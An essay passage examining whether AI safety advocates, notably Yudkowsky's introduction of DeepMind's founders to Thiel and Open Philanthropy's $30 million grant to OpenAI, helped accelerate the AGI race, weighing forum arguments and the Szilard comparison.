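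The money mattered a lot. Hassabis recalled at Stanford in 2026 that the plan to "solve intelligence" had confused British investors, and that DeepMind's only funding was a couple of million dollars. It was running out while an early program spent months playing the video game Pong without winning a point. The founders might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky, since they were already at a conference that Thiel paid for. But few other investors would have backed them in 2010.

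On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to find funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

This was a cruel compliment to someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman was trolling him. If so, the tweet may exaggerate, but its claim about DeepMind is accurate. Its claim about OpenAI is plausible, because Altman was retelling Bostrom's argument about superintelligence a few months before he proposed a lab to Musk, and many of the ideas in that argument came from the circle around Yudkowsky.

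Yudkowsky did not regard OpenAI as his achievement. He said on a podcast that after its creation he cried alone late at night and thought, "We will not rise above." He and Nate Soares say they warned Altman and Musk against founding it. In an interview reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky calls OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and says that every AI company should shut down.

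That is a fair answer about OpenAI but not about DeepMind, whose founders he helped to find money when they were openly trying to build AGI. As a young man he had wanted to build AGI too, and he only gradually came to think that making it friendly might be impossible.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, which advises Dustin Moskovitz on his charitable giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that AI might transform the world within 20 years and that, if so, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky was to visit about once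 a week and encourage AI safety research.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it listed Alexander's essay against openness among its sources. It believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view. OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, which the lab could spend on anything.

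The foundation also disclosed a conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI approval as a safety project, which was more valuable than the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. On the Effective Altruism Forum, others later worried that such approval had led talented effective altruists to work at OpenAI. One also complained that Open Philanthropy's explanation left out the most important danger, that the grant might speed up progress towards AGI.

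Defenders of the grant replied that OpenAI already existed and would have found the money elsewhere. One of them, who had gone back over correspondence from the time, thought that without the grant it would just have set up its company and sought investors earlier. An opponent answered with a model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one breakthrough is then:

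*1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of draws*

A lab with $100 million has a 63% chance of succeeding, and another $30 million raises it to 73%. A lab with $1 billion is already almost certain to succeed, so the extra money makes no difference. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. The defenders pointed to the $1 billion pledged at OpenAI's launch, but most of that never arrived, and by 2018 OpenAI was struggling to raise money from donors. The grant provided $10 million a year, nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in its first year, so it is hard to believe that the money had no effect, though Microsoft might have invested sooner without it.

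It is also unclear what the board seat achieved. One forum participant had heard that it led to good changes at OpenAI, but that confidentiality agreements prevented anyone from describing them. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not count the grant among the foundation's better or worse ones. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought that OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place.

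### Is a warner to blame for what the warning inspires?

By 2021 some effective altruists were asking whether their movement had done more harm than good. Alexander Berger, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, told 80,000 Hours that the physicist Michael Nielsen thought one of its biggest effects had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had given the possibility too little attention. On the forum, one member argued that if OpenAI's launch was as harmful as Yudkowsky said, then even a small part in making AI safety popular might outweigh all the good the movement had done.

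The claim that safety advocates helped to start the race covers both influence and practical help, which should be judged separately. Bostrom wrote a book, and some of its readers decided for themselves to build what it warned about. An author can help cause such a decision without being to blame for it. But Yudkowsky, by making an introduction to Thiel, and Open Philanthropy, by making a grant, gave practical help to people who had announced that they were building AGI. Anyone who gives such help shares responsibility for what follows, even if they meant to make the lab safer.

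Safety advocates cannot be fully cleared of helping to start the race, however. Anyone who argues that superintelligence could kill everybody is also arguing that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, and an ambitious reader may remember only that part. Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017) reports that Musk reasoned in a similar way, thinking it better to try to build "super-A.I." first and distribute it than to leave it with a technological or political elite. In the same article, Thiel worried that Musk's warnings might themselves be speeding up AI research. Legg had feared a similar effect in 2011, when he wrote that raising awareness could start an arms race, and after 2015 this effect was foreseeable to anyone in the field.

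In his interview Yudkowsky compared himself to Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to explain why he does not concentrate on AI's present harms. The comparison is awkward for him because Szilard's own warning helped to start the American bomb project. In 1939 Szilard helped to write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Unlike Yudkowsky, who opposed OpenAI from the start, Szilard asked the government to support the research.

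### Would silence have been better?

If the safety advocates had kept quiet, Google, Baidu and Microsoft would still have competed for Hinton's team. Many researchers also needed no encouragement to work on AI. Hinton once told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

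Without the warnings, the race would probably have been slower, but between companies that took the danger less seriously. One contributor to an online discussion of Yudkowsky's record had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or a technology giant with no interest in the risks, and thought it was better that DeepMind and OpenAI were leading instead. That argument is persuasive only if the technology giants would have tried to build AGI soon without DeepMind and OpenAI pushing them, and there is little evidence that they would have.

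In the forum debate, one participant suggested that if the grant to OpenAI had made the race 0.001% faster but the lab 5% more focused on safety, it was an amazingly good trade. Another was inclined to think that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the shift in focus would do good, but was very unsure. If AGI was 20 years away, a 0.001% speed-up would shorten that time by less than two hours, and a 0.1% speed-up by about a week. At that scale the trade looks excellent. If the time lost was actually closer to three years, the highest estimate in the forum, the safety work would have to be worth about 15% of all the time available.

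When asked whether his followers might turn to violence, Yudkowsky said it would be "a foolish way for humanity to go extinct" to refuse to discuss a threat to all life because someone might twist the words and do "something stupid". The same argument applies to the fear that warnings might inspire another lab. Without the warnings, there would have been fewer safety researchers and less public pressure on the companies, and officials would have learned of the danger mainly from firms with products to sell. The advocates could have given those warnings without also finding investors for DeepMind and money for OpenAI.
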